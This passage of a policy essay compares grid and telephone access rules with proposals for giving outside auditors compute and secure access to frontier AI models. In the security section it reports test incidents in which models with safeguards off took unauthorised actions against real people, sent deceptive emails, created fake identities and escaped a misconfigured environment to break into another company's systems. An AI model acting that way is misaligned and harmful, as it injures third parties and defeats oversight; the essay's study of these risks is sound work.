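Total capability is the most power that a route can safely carry. It varies with conditions, since a wire can carry more in cold weather. FERC's *Currently Effective Pro Forma OATT* (2021) records that FERC added an attachment on line ratings to the standard tariff in December 2021. The reliability margin allows for forecasting errors and surprises. The reserve for local supply lets local suppliers bring in power from elsewhere if their own plants fail. If a route can carry 1,000 megawatts, the two margins take 50 and 100, and existing commitments take 700, the sum is

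1,000 − 50 − 100 − 700 = 150 megawatts

The owner does this calculation itself, so the definitions matter a great deal. According to FERC's instructions, as quoted by NERC, the organisation that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, existing commitments include the needs of the owner's own local customers, older contracts, reservations and long-term customers' rights to renew. Owners may not also count a reserve for emergencies as a commitment, because the two margins already cover emergencies. An owner that counted the 50-megawatt margin twice would report only 100 megawatts free. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Calculation of Available Transfer Capability* (2009) approved six common standards for calculating these quantities.

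### A request for 200 megawatts

Suppose a power marketer wants 200 megawatts on that route for a year. Under FERC's *Open Access Transmission Tariff* (2020), it applies through the public information system at least 60 days before the month when service would start and pays a deposit of one month's charge. The system timestamps the application, which determines its place in the queue.

The owner has 30 days to say whether it can provide the service or needs to study the request. Here it needs a study, because only 150 megawatts are free. The marketer has 15 days to sign an agreement to pay for the study, and the owner then has 60 days to complete it. The owner must work as diligently as it does on studies for itself, and must hand over its working papers with the result so that the marketer can check the claim that the line is full.

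The owner must offer the available 150 megawatts now, even though it can't yet carry the full request. If the marketer agrees to pay, the owner must also try to expand the network to carry the other 50. That requires a second study, again with a 60-day target. Including paperwork, about seven months can pass between the application and the end of the second study, before construction starts.

The marketer has two ways to get the 50 megawatts sooner. The owner may be able to relieve the bottleneck by running different power plants, at the marketer's expense. Or the marketer can accept service that the owner may cut before other reserved service during a stated number of hours a year or under stated conditions.

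If the two sides can't agree on terms, the marketer can still get service by telling the owner to file an unsigned contract with FERC and promising to pay whatever rate FERC eventually finds reasonable. A drafter should copy this clause for AI, because an auditor with 20 business days could otherwise lose them all to a price dispute.

The penalty for late studies is weaker. An owner that finishes more than 20 per cent of its studies for outsiders late over two quarters in a row must notify FERC. If at least 10 per cent are late in each of the next two quarters, it owes $500 for each day a study is late. A study two months late would cost the owner about $30,000, which is little to a utility protecting a large sale.

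### Who loses service first

Grid customers can buy firm service, which reserves capacity, or non-firm service, which uses whatever capacity is left. Non-firm service lasts between an hour and a month, and the owner has no duty to plan its network to accommodate it. When several customers want the same non-firm capacity, the request for the longest period has priority. If the periods are equal, a request that commits the customer to buy goes ahead of one that doesn't, and after that the highest-priced request has priority.

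The owner can interrupt non-firm service for commercial reasons, such as a new request for firm service, but can curtail firm service only when reliability is at risk. Even then, it cuts non-firm customers first, starting with those who bought by the hour.

Suppose a fault forces the owner to cut 100 megawatts from a route that carries 60 megawatts of non-firm service and 800 of firm service. Of the firm service, 500 megawatts supply the owner's local customers and 300 belong to outsiders. If cutting any of these transactions would relieve the fault equally well, the owner first drops all 60 megawatts of non-firm service. It then cuts the remaining 40 megawatts by reducing all firm service by 5 per cent, so local customers lose 25 megawatts and outsiders lose 15. The tariff requires the owner to treat outsiders comparably with its local customers as far as practicable, so taking all 40 megawatts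 from outsiders would break the rule.

### Prices based on cost

FERC generally bases transmission prices on the network's cost. Suppose a network costs $180 million a year to own and run, including the profit that FERC allows, and customers use 5,000 megawatts at the peak. Each megawatt would then cost $36,000 a year, or $3,000 a month. The marketer's deposit on 200 megawatts would be $600,000, and a year's service on the 150 megawatts that fit would cost $5.4 million.

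*Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 1* (Kershaw, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that charges of this kind still recover most of the transmission costs that FERC approves, usually through formulas that owners update every year. FERC also lets an owner charge the cost of expansion where that is higher than the ordinary rate, but not both. If the upgrade for the last 50 megawatts cost $2.4 million a year, each of those megawatts would be priced at $48,000 a year. Few owners price transmission this way, because it is complicated and requires a lot of evidence. The main exception is new power plants, which usually pay directly for the upgrades they trigger.

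The underlying principle is that whoever causes a cost, or benefits from the spending, should pay it. In March 2026 the largest technology companies accepted a version of this principle in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Kershaw and colleagues describe as a promise to pay for all the power and infrastructure their new data centres need. Under the same principle, a developer that builds a dangerous model should pay for auditing it, because the developer created the need for the audit, and a researcher who wants to use the model for other work should pay for that use.

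### From first-come to first-ready

Time stamps worked only while queues were short. The queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid, which is separate from the queue for carriage, held more than 10,000 requests at the end of 2022. Owners completed 2,179 connection studies that year and issued 68 per cent of them late, according to FERC.

Serving requests strictly in order made the problem worse. A company could join the queue without showing it could build anything. It might apply at five sites while meaning to use one, and each time it withdrew, the owner might have to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue.

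FERC changed the system in 2023 with Order No. 2023. Owners now study applications in groups, over 150 days, and divide the cost among the group's members. Applicants must put down larger deposits and show, when they apply, that they control 90 per cent of the land they need. They pay a penalty for withdrawing if this materially raises other applicants' costs or delays them. Owners must publish a map of available capacity that companies can check before applying. Owners can also no longer excuse a missed deadline by saying they made "reasonable efforts" to meet it, and now face penalties for missing one.

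An AI queue would attract speculative applications too, especially if access were free. Auditors could prove their readiness in a different way, by showing that they have a licence, a written test plan, working test software and staff who have passed any security checks. Large cash deposits would mostly keep out universities and new auditors, so the penalty for withdrawing without good reason could instead be losing a place in the next round.

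### The computing power one audit needs

Whether capacity is a serious obstacle depends on how much of it an audit uses. An audit that gives a model 500 tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 400,000 tokens per attempt, would use 2 billion tokens, or 100 million a day over 20 days.

Anthropic lists *Claude Fable 5.2* at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an audit of 5,000 attempts, each using 300,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, would cost $12,000 for input and $20,000 for output.

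A model that works through a task in steps also rereads the earlier text at each step. If an attempt takes 40 steps and the model rereads an average of 200,000 tokens at each one, the rereading comes to 8 million tokens per attempt, far more than the new text. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text it has kept in a temporary store, so this adds $8,000 and brings the total to $40,000. Storing the text would add several thousand dollars more. An auditor whose software didn't use the store would pay $320,000 for the same rereading, so technical help from the developer can matter more than a discount.

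Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out how fast customers may use the model and how much they may spend. If the audit ran evenly around the clock, it would compare with the three standard tiers as follows.

| | Monthly spending | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start tier, limit | $500 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Build tier, limit | $1,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 |
| Scale tier, limit | $200,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 |
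| The audit | $40,000 | about 52,000 | about 17,000 |

Even the lowest tier is fast enough for the audit, but the spending caps are too low. At $2,000 a day, the audit would use up a Start account's monthly limit in six hours and a Build account's in twelve. Anthropic would then pause the account until the next month unless it agreed to raise the limit. Charnock and colleagues worry that rate limits may stop evaluators from getting statistically significant results. In this audit, a spending cap would stop them much sooner than a rate limit would.

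A customer on the Scale tier could get through the audit's 2 billion tokens in about ten and a half hours. A developer that sells service on those terms would struggle to argue that it lacks the capacity for one audit of a released model.

Running the tasks costs more if the auditor needs several versions. The sample definition in the section on the developer's duties includes up to two models, each in three forms. Running every task on all six would take 12 billion tokens and cost $240,000 at the same prices. That is still less than the roughly $400,000 in free credits that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation, and a small part of the $10 million budgeted for an audit in the earlier example.

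### How developers ration what they have

Published limits are a poor substitute for reserved capacity. Anthropic describes them as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums", which in grid terms makes the ordinary service non-firm. Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's use can grow, so an auditor that starts thousands of attempts at once may get errors while well under the published rate. Chen's (2026) guide for software developers describes a separate "overloaded" error that customers on any tier can get when Anthropic runs out of capacity.

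Anthropic sets the tightest limits on its best generally available model. On the Start tier, a customer can send Fable 5.2 a quarter as much input per minute as it can send the cheaper Opus 5.5. New organisations may begin on an evaluation tier with even lower limits, which Anthropic raises as they build a history of use. This is a sensible way to catch fraud, but it would put a newly licensed auditor behind companies that have been customers for years. The grid also favours established customers by letting those with contracts of five years or more renew ahead of newcomers if they match the length of the competing offer.

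The limits can also change suddenly. MindStudio's *Claude API Token Limits Just Jumped 10x* describes the lowest tier's input limit rising from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute on one day in 2026. Customers can't tell whether Anthropic brought new chips into service, moved existing ones from other work, or decided that it had been too cautious. They also can't infer anything about the chips training the next model from an "overloaded" error, which means only that the servers for customers were full at that moment.

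### Why "full" means something different

A power line can't do anything but carry power. A developer can use many of its chips to train new models, to run models for its own staff or to serve customers, and it can move them from one use to another. Suppose it has 100,000 chips. It keeps 5,000 spare for failures and sudden demand, and uses 30,000 for customers, 20,000 for staff and 45,000 for training. The grid formula gives

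100,000 − 5,000 − 30,000 − 20,000 − 45,000 = 0

All of the developer's chips are taken, but only because it has counted its own plans as commitments. If the rule recognised only the chips held as spares and those under contract to customers, 65,000 chips would be available, and outsiders could claim most of the developer's capacity. FERC avoided having to decide whether such plans should count because a utility's biggest prior commitment is to local customers it has a legal duty to supply, whereas nothing obliges a developer to train its next model this month.

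A statute should state how much computing power an auditor gets and let the developer decide which of its other activities to cut back. The regulator then doesn't have to judge whether a training run is worth more than a product launch. A developer could still misreport a shortage that affects how quickly the auditor gets its answers, and that should be handled through enforcement.

The duty to expand doesn't carry over directly either. A grid owner must try to build more capacity if the customer pays, but no law obliges an AI developer to buy chips for outsiders. For audits before release, a drafter can get much the same effect by barring release until the auditor has had its full time. A chip shortage would then delay the release and lose the developer sales, which gives it a strong reason to find the chips. This would not work for internal models that the developer never plans to release,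 so those need a fixed date by which access must begin.

Developers short of capacity can also run a model on another company's machines, an option that owners of lines lack. Anthropic already offers Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A shortage on the developer's own servers is therefore a weak excuse for refusing researchers access to a released model, though moving an unreleased model without safeguards to another company's data centre would raise security questions.

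### Staff and separate machines

A developer may run short of qualified staff before it runs short of chips. Charnock and colleagues note that the precautions around deep access take staff time and experience. The developer may have nobody who has set up such precautions before, or may need the same people elsewhere. If only three engineers can prepare a model so that outsiders can read its internal values, and each audit occupies one of them for four weeks, the company can host three such audits at a time, however many chips it owns.

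Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and researchers follow a common standard, which leaves less to negotiate, and that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the work. These steps help with administration but don't produce more engineers who understand the model's internals, so a rule for deep access should also give developers time to train some before the duty begins.

Separate machines are another hidden cost. An ordinary endpoint keeps its chips busy by handling many customers' requests on them. A version that was never trained to refuse has different weights, so the developer has to load it on separate machines, which sit idle whenever the auditor is reading results. Suppose the version needs 64 chips at $3 an hour each. Keeping them for the 28 calendar days of the audit costs about $129,000, more than three times the $40,000 the tokens would cost at list price.

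The grid's group studies offer a partial answer to both problems. The developer's engineers could set up the special version once for each release, and every approved auditor could use it during the same 20 days. With three auditors, the machines would cost $43,000 per auditor. An auditor that wasn't ready would miss the window, so the regulator would have to announce the dates well ahead. Otherwise the arrangement would favour organisations like METR, which already have their software and staff in place.

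### Researchers who use the model as labour

An audit ends when the auditor has answered its question, but researchers who use a model as labour can always find more for it to do. *Model access for third-parties* describes a scenario in which outside groups direct billions of dollars' worth of AI work towards safety. An organisation with 50 researchers, each running 20 AI agents that each use 5 million tokens a day, would use 5 billion tokens a day, two and a half times as much as the whole audit. At the audit's average price of $20 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. If the next model is better, the researchers will want to run more agents.

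No fixed allowance could satisfy a demand like that, so access has to be rationed partly by price. The post proposes that developers serve outsiders without a markup, with philanthropists expected to cover the cost. Donors who plan to spend heavily on computing power could invest in it now, so that their funds would grow if prices rose. Philanthropic funding is possible, but the sums are large. The roughly $71 million METR recently raised would pay for the 50 researchers' agents for less than two years.

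The post also predicts that frontier models will become more expensive, because they will use more chips and the chips will have more valuable uses. The latest price change was a decrease, however, with Fable 5.2 costing 20 per cent less per token than Fable 5.1. A researcher's bill can still rise if each task takes more tokens, or if cheaper tokens make it worthwhile to run more agents.

Selling "at cost" would require someone to decide which costs count. Suppose a developer spends $5 on chips and power for every million tokens it serves. It also spent $2 billion on training and expects to sell 500 trillion tokens before it replaces the model, which adds $4 per million. The cost is then $5 or $9, depending on whether outsiders should contribute to training. FERC would include the equivalent of the $4, because transmission customers pay for the lines as well as for running them. But a power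 line lasts for decades, and its owner can forecast its use fairly well. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice in about five months, so a full review of costs might end after the model had been replaced.

A simpler rule would entitle researchers to the lowest price that any customer pays for similar volumes. For an unreleased model, they could pay the price of the model it will replace until the regulator set the proper price, as in FERC's procedure for unsigned contracts. Neither rule guarantees a price that researchers can afford, but both stop a developer from using price to exclude particular outsiders.

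### Five ways to share the capacity

It is best for the developer to supply the computing power for audits that the law requires, because the audit in the example costs little compared with a frontier model and the developer caused the need for it. But an auditor that has to ask the developer for more free credits is less independent, however its fee is arranged, because it has a reason to avoid annoying the company. The statute should therefore state the allowance, perhaps 3 billion tokens for an audit expected to need 2 billion, and let the regulator approve more. The extra billion would cover repeating failed tests, and the limit would give the auditor a reason to write efficient software.

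A legislature could reserve a share of the developer's capacity for research. One per cent of the 100,000 chips would be 1,000, enough for about 15 of the 64-chip audits at once. At $3 an hour, the reserve would cost some $26 million a year if all of it displaced other work. In practice the developer could use idle reserved chips for training and return them at a day's notice, much as a grid owner must let others use capacity that it is holding for future growth. The statute would have to measure the share against all the developer's chips, because if it counted only those serving customers, the developer could shrink the reserve by moving chips to training. A reserve protects researchers' independence well, provided that a public body decides who may use it. Grid customers may resell unused capacity to other eligible customers, but researchers shouldn't be able to sell their unused allotments,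 because the licence to use a model without safeguards belongs to the organisation that passed the checks.

Off-peak service is much cheaper to provide, and developers already sell something like it. Anthropic processes large batches of requests at half price when the customer doesn't need an immediate answer. In September 2026 it listed the restricted model Claude Mythos 5.1 at $5 and $25 per million tokens in batches, against $10 and $50 normally. Batch service suits a long list of separate questions better than the audit's tasks, where each of the 40 steps depends on the one before. The auditor could send the same step of all 5,000 attempts together. If each batch took an hour, the work would take 40 hours, but if each took a day, it would take 40 days, twice the time allowed. An off-peak service for auditors would therefore need a guaranteed maximum delay. Using off-peak service does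 no harm to auditors' independence, since every customer gets the same automatic treatment.

With public credits, a government agency would decide who gets help, and could issue approved researchers vouchers to use with any developer. Researchers would owe nothing to the companies. They might still hesitate to study a model that the government relied on, so an independent panel should award the vouchers. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and much of their money could become profit for the developers. If a developer charged $20 for tokens that cost it $9 to provide, $100 million of vouchers would include $55 million of profit. A legislature that funds credits should require developers to charge the cost-based price in return.

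Even when supply is large, someone has to decide which requests go first when there isn't enough capacity for all of them. Grid operators rank customers by the kind of service they bought and, for non-firm service, by how long they want it and what they will pay. For AI, it is better to rank requests by risk. Investigations of ongoing incidents could come first, then audits that must be finished before a release, then studies of dangerous abilities, and then general research. When the servers were overloaded, the developer would slow these down in the reverse order, and would slow the audits no more than its own safety tests. Ranking by risk needs no extra chips, but it gives power to whoever does the ranking. The regulator should do it, because a developer would be tempted to favour the questions it found least awkward.

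A regulator would also make mistakes, and might keep postponing research into a danger that few experts took seriously. To guard against this, it could set aside part of the research capacity and award it by lottery. FERC used a lottery when owners first opened their lines under the tariff. It treated all applications for firm service from the first 60 days as simultaneous, and required an independent party to draw their order.

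## Writing the security conditions

A developer with spare chips and an agreed price can still deny an auditor access by claiming it would be unsafe. Network owners have made the same argument for decades, and some of the dangers they cited were real.

### Safety rules on the grid

The electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Congress made them mandatory in 2005, in section 215 of the Federal Power Act. NERC writes the standards, FERC approves them, and a company that breaks one can face a penalty of more than $1 million a day. Under one standard, line owners must put their technical requirements for new connections in writing and supply them on request, so a generator can learn them before it applies.

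FERC may approve a standard only if it is not unduly discriminatory. Under Section 215, FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but must not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. An AI statute could likewise have security specialists advise on how someone might steal a model, while the regulator decides for itself whether a precaution shuts auditors out.

NERC's cyber-security standards sort control systems by the damage their misuse could do. A company must confirm a person's identity, check seven years of their criminal history and train them before giving them remote or unescorted physical access to the more important systems. Other visitors need an escort, and the company logs their visits. When an employee leaves, the company has 24 hours to cut off their remote and unescorted access. The standards treat contractors and employees alike because the risk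 depends on what a person can reach.

Detailed engineering data about the grid could also help someone plan an attack, but companies that want to connect a power plant need some of it. Since 2003 FERC has released such data only to people who identify themselves, explain why they need it and sign a confidentiality agreement. An official weighs the requester's need against the data's sensitivity, and the requester can appeal a refusal. The restricted status lasts at most five years unless FERC renews it.

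### The telephone company's ban on outside devices

The closest precedent for a dispute over AI security is from the telephone network. For much of the twentieth century, AT&T's customers rented their telephones from the company, which made them through its subsidiary Western Electric. AT&T's tariff forbade customers to attach any device the telephone company had not supplied. The company argued that outside equipment could injure its repair workers, damage its exchanges and disrupt other people's calls, and that one company had to be responsible for the whole system.

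The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear. The FCC sided with AT&T, but the D.C. Circuit overruled the agency in 1956. The court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them privately without harming the public. AT&T read the decision narrowly and kept forbidding most other devices.

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold one of those devices. His Carterfone was a cradle that linked a telephone to a two-way radio without an electrical connection to the telephone line. A worker in an oil field could radio a base station, where an operator dialled a number and placed the handset in the cradle so the worker could talk to the person called. Carter sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers that using one broke the tariff. He sued under the antitrust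 laws, and the court sent the tariff question to the FCC.

In its *Carterfone* decision of June 1968, the FCC found that the Carterfone did not harm the telephone network. It struck down the ban on connecting outside devices as unreasonable and unduly discriminatory, because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Telephone companies could still bar equipment that caused real harm, and they could propose technical standards.

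AT&T replaced the ban with a condition. From January 1969, customers could attach their own equipment, but in most cases only through a protective unit that the telephone company supplied and charged for. The same equipment needed no protective unit if the customer rented it from AT&T.

A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1970 that uncontrolled connections to the telephone network could put dangerous voltages on the lines, send signals that were too strong and disrupt the switching equipment. But the panel thought a programme of standards and certification could prevent these problems as well as protective units could. The FCC adopted such a programme in 1975, in Part 68 of its rules, and the programme survived a court challenge in 1977.

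Under Part 68, a manufacturer tests a type of device against published limits and registers it, and any customer can then plug one into a standard jack. The telephone companies' own equipment must meet the same limits. The rules define harm as any of four things: an electrical hazard to the company's workers, damage to its equipment, a malfunction of its billing equipment, or worse service for people who are not on the call. A company can disconnect a harmful device, but where practicable it must first notify the customer. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the FCC and give them a chance to fix the fault.

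Carter won the right to connect devices to AT&T's network in 1968, but customers waited most of another decade for a condition that did not favour the company. A statute that grants access to AI models but lets developers write the security terms would risk the same delay. A developer could, for instance, require every auditor to rent a "secure testing suite" while its own staff tested the same model without one.

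Registration also suggests a way to avoid negotiating security separately for each audit. An independent laboratory could inspect an auditor's testing environment once and certify that a model cannot reach the internet from inside it and that old accounts stop working. Every developer would then have to accept the certificate.

### What is different about a model

A competitor can learn a good deal about building a model from the model's answers, whereas a power company does not learn how to build a grid by sending electricity over a rival's lines. A model can also take actions of its own.

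One risk is distillation, or training a copy on a model's answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have done this through large numbers of automated queries. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI alleged abuse of its programming interface, not improper access to it. Anyone with an account can try this, so giving an auditor access adds to the risk mainly when it includes information that customers don't get, such as log-probabilities or the model's unedited reasoning.

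An auditor may also learn how the developer trains its models. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they warn that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. In the best-known recent case, US prosecutors brought new charges in 2025 against an insider, a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Outsiders' login credentials are another weak point. In August 2025 thieves stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that businesses had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy large volumes of data. NTIA also identifies a risk to the people whose personal details appear in the data that an auditor examines.

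Stolen weights are the most serious loss, because a company cannot recall a copied model the way it can change a stolen password. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Of the real incidents that Hurel and colleagues use to illustrate the risks they describe, only this one began with access for researchers. That is mildly reassuring, but few outsiders have ever had deep access to a closed model, and companies disclose few incidents.

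Much more recent evidence shows that unguarded models can do harm during tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off key cybersecurity classifiers. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and began building network controls and live monitoring.

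Nolan also describes a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in which an outside contractor, Irregular, misconfigured the environment. The model reached the internet, broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed breaches during safety tests of their own models.

Criminals also misuse models that have their safeguards on. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations. A criminal who obtained a version without safeguards could do more harm.

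So far, the most common problem in testing has been a model escaping the test environment, and nobody in these cases accused the testers of theft. The first condition for testing a model without safeguards should therefore be a secure environment, and this should apply to the developer's own testers too.

### The RUSI framework

Hurel and colleagues' report for RUSI, published in May 2026, is the fullest attempt to match security risks to kinds of access. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. It names seven risks:

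- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from stolen know-how
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The framework treats real-world harm, such as a cyberattack, as a possible result of these. For each kind of access, it rates how far that access would contribute to each risk. These are some of the ratings:

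| What the outsider can do | Theft | Tampering | Bypassed safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | None listed | High | Low |
| Read its internals | High | None listed | Medium | High |
| Change its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | None listed | Medium | Low | High |
| See test results | None listed | Low | Medium | High |

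The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they don't measure how often anything happens. They also depend on the precautions in place. The framework rates changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, largely because a tampered model could affect everyone who uses it. But an auditor who retrains a separate copy, which the developer then deletes, cannot affect the public version.

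Most of the precautions in the framework are ordinary cyber-security: hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, session logs, and a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins. Developers are responsible for the technical measures and share responsibility for most of the others with the evaluator.

One proposed contract term would prohibit "distillation-style" logging of data during an evaluation. This term needs care because the model's answers are an auditor's main evidence, but a file of them is also what someone would need to train a copy of the model. A better term would let the auditor keep the answers in encrypted storage until a fixed date and forbid anyone from training a model on them.

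The report recommends a shared vocabulary for levels of access, common standards for granting and ending it, and regular revision as companies share information about incidents. RUSI's web page for the report puts another recommendation first: "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". Google paid for some of this work and has an interest in strict precautions, which makes the warning somewhat more credible. But the framework has no test for deciding when a precaution is too strict, and its ratings do not include how much each precaution hinders the audit.

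### How the US government came to influence access

A developer may not be free to set its own security conditions. In early 2026 the US government's main role was to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that these agreements were no substitute for independent testing, partly because the centre describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government.

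The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, went further by calling for a classified test of models' cyber abilities and letting the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

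Ten days later the government used a compulsory power it already had. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that an export-control directive had barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

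According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that the government had learned of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that this had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Officials may have known more than they told the company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

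On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. According to a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, the government had requested the limited preview, and OpenAI had told it who the partners were. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access. OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch about a week later.

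Officials and companies disagreed about how voluntary this was. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited unnamed people who said the government would have to approve each partner for future early releases. A White House official replied that companies alone decided the timing and scope of their releases. One of CNBC's sources linked the approvals to Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the clearinghouse and the model-access framework as separate, so the source may have confused the two.

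The administration agreed the voluntary framework with leading companies in August but did not publish it. Nolan's sources said it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a national-security risk, and that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, models would reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and even the developer's staff would have limited use of them. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing to become trusted partners without knowing how the programme worked. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had mostly been left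 out of the preview. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* quoted a policy analyst who had filed a public-records request for the framework.

An access statute has to work alongside these powers. If auditors counted as "trusted partners", their 20 business days could begin only after the government's 30 days, and the two reviews would take about 58 days. The statute should let the reviews run at the same time. It should also address exclusions based on nationality. The June directive would have excluded the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards, and any foreign member of an American audit team. To exclude an auditor, the government should have to give the regulator written reasons, in secret if necessary, and set an end date for the exclusion. The regulator could then appoint a replacement.

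### Matching the conditions to the access

One group told NTIA that auditors need to simulate what a thief could do with stolen weights. The most dangerous models therefore need the deepest examination, so strict security cannot simply mean limiting researchers to shallow access. The illustrative allocation below uses precautions described by Charnock and colleagues and by Hurel and colleagues, and tightens them as the possible damage grows.

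| Condition | Released model, safeguards on | Unreleased or unguarded model | Internals and retraining through an endpoint | Weights, training data or security plans | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Named account | Each user verified, with a security key | Same | Same, plus a check at the door | Small delay; no anonymous testers |
| Logging | Ordinary logs | Full log, contents sealed | Same | Same, plus a record of every file opened | Developer may learn the test questions |
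| Supervised room | No | No | No | Yes | Shorter hours, travel, less privacy |
| Secure computing | No | Isolated network | Isolated network; analysis on developer's servers | Sealed machines with no export | Slower work, fewer tools |
| Staff vetting | No | Background check | Same | Fuller check, renewed regularly | Weeks of delay; some experts excluded |
| Limits on working for rivals | No | No | No development work for rivals during the audit | Same, for six months afterwards | Fewer available auditors |

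Identity checks are the least burdensome of these conditions. OpenAI already runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber that vets security researchers before giving them less restricted models.

Logging can undermine an audit by exposing the test questions to the developer. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. If engineers could read an auditor's 500 test tasks in similar logs, they could train the next version to pass them. The developer's software can monitor for theft or a model escaping its environment without showing anyone the questions. Its security staff should be able to read the logged tasks only after giving the regulator a specific reason.

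A supervised room has the most obvious drawback, because it limits the hours an auditor can work. The audit priced earlier ran around the clock for 20 days, or 480 hours. In a room open eight hours a day, the same work would take 60 working days. An escort could also see which files interested the auditor. A room makes sense for reading a document about the developer's security, which takes an afternoon, but not for running thousands of tests.

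Secure computing can replace a physical room for some work. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools are still inefficient for very large computations, and that enclaves need all the parties online at once. A drawback of an isolated network is that a model may behave differently if it detects that the websites on it are fake.

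A limit on how fast data can leave the developer's servers is often cheaper. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte, while the text of a 2-billion-token audit fills about 8 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, the text would take a little over two hours to transfer and the weights nearly 12 days, which gives the developer time to notice a theft. Hidden-layer values, at 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, would fill 40 terabytes for just one layer over the whole audit, so the auditor would have to analyse them on the developer's servers and take away only the results.

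Background checks should be part of licensing, because a six-week check is longer than the audit. One check should satisfy every developer.

A ban on working for rivals protects trade secrets, but in a small profession it can quickly leave too few auditors available. Suppose a specialist spends two months a year auditing each of six developers. A one-year ban on all work for competitors would confine that person to one developer, so covering all six would take six specialists. Auditors who see several developers can also tell which one's precautions are unusually weak. The restriction in the table therefore bars auditors from helping a rival build models but allows them to audit rivals.

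### The test of a fair condition

The table cannot anticipate every precaution that a developer might want, so the statute also needs a general test. A developer could impose a security condition only if:

1. The condition appears in a written standard that the regulator has approved and published, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
2. It applies equally to all outsiders with comparable access, and to the developer's own staff unless outsiders pose an additional risk that the developer can identify.
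3. It is no stricter than the risk requires, and no easier condition would work about as well.
4. The auditor can appeal to the regulator, which must decide within five business days.

AT&T's protective unit would have passed the first part because it was in a public tariff, but failed the second because AT&T's own equipment did not need it. The 2026 review framework fails the first part as long as it stays secret. The third part resembles the "narrowly tailored" wording in the FRONTIER Act but would cover every security risk.

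Suppose a developer requires an auditor to use the helpful-only version in a supervised room, although its own biology testers use it on company laptops. The developer says it cannot control what is installed on the auditor's computers. This is a real difference, so the condition may pass the second part, but it fails the third because the developer could lend the auditor the same laptops that its staff use.

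On appeal, the developer should have to prove that the condition is necessary, because it knows its own systems and the threats to them. It could show the regulator sensitive evidence in private. The auditor would work under the disputed condition until the decision, and if the condition was found unnecessary, the audit would be extended by the days lost to it. But in an emergency, such as when the developer sees its weights leaving the network or a model attacking a real website, it must be able to cut the connection at once. It would then have 24 hours to report what it did, like a grid operator who departs from the standards of conduct.

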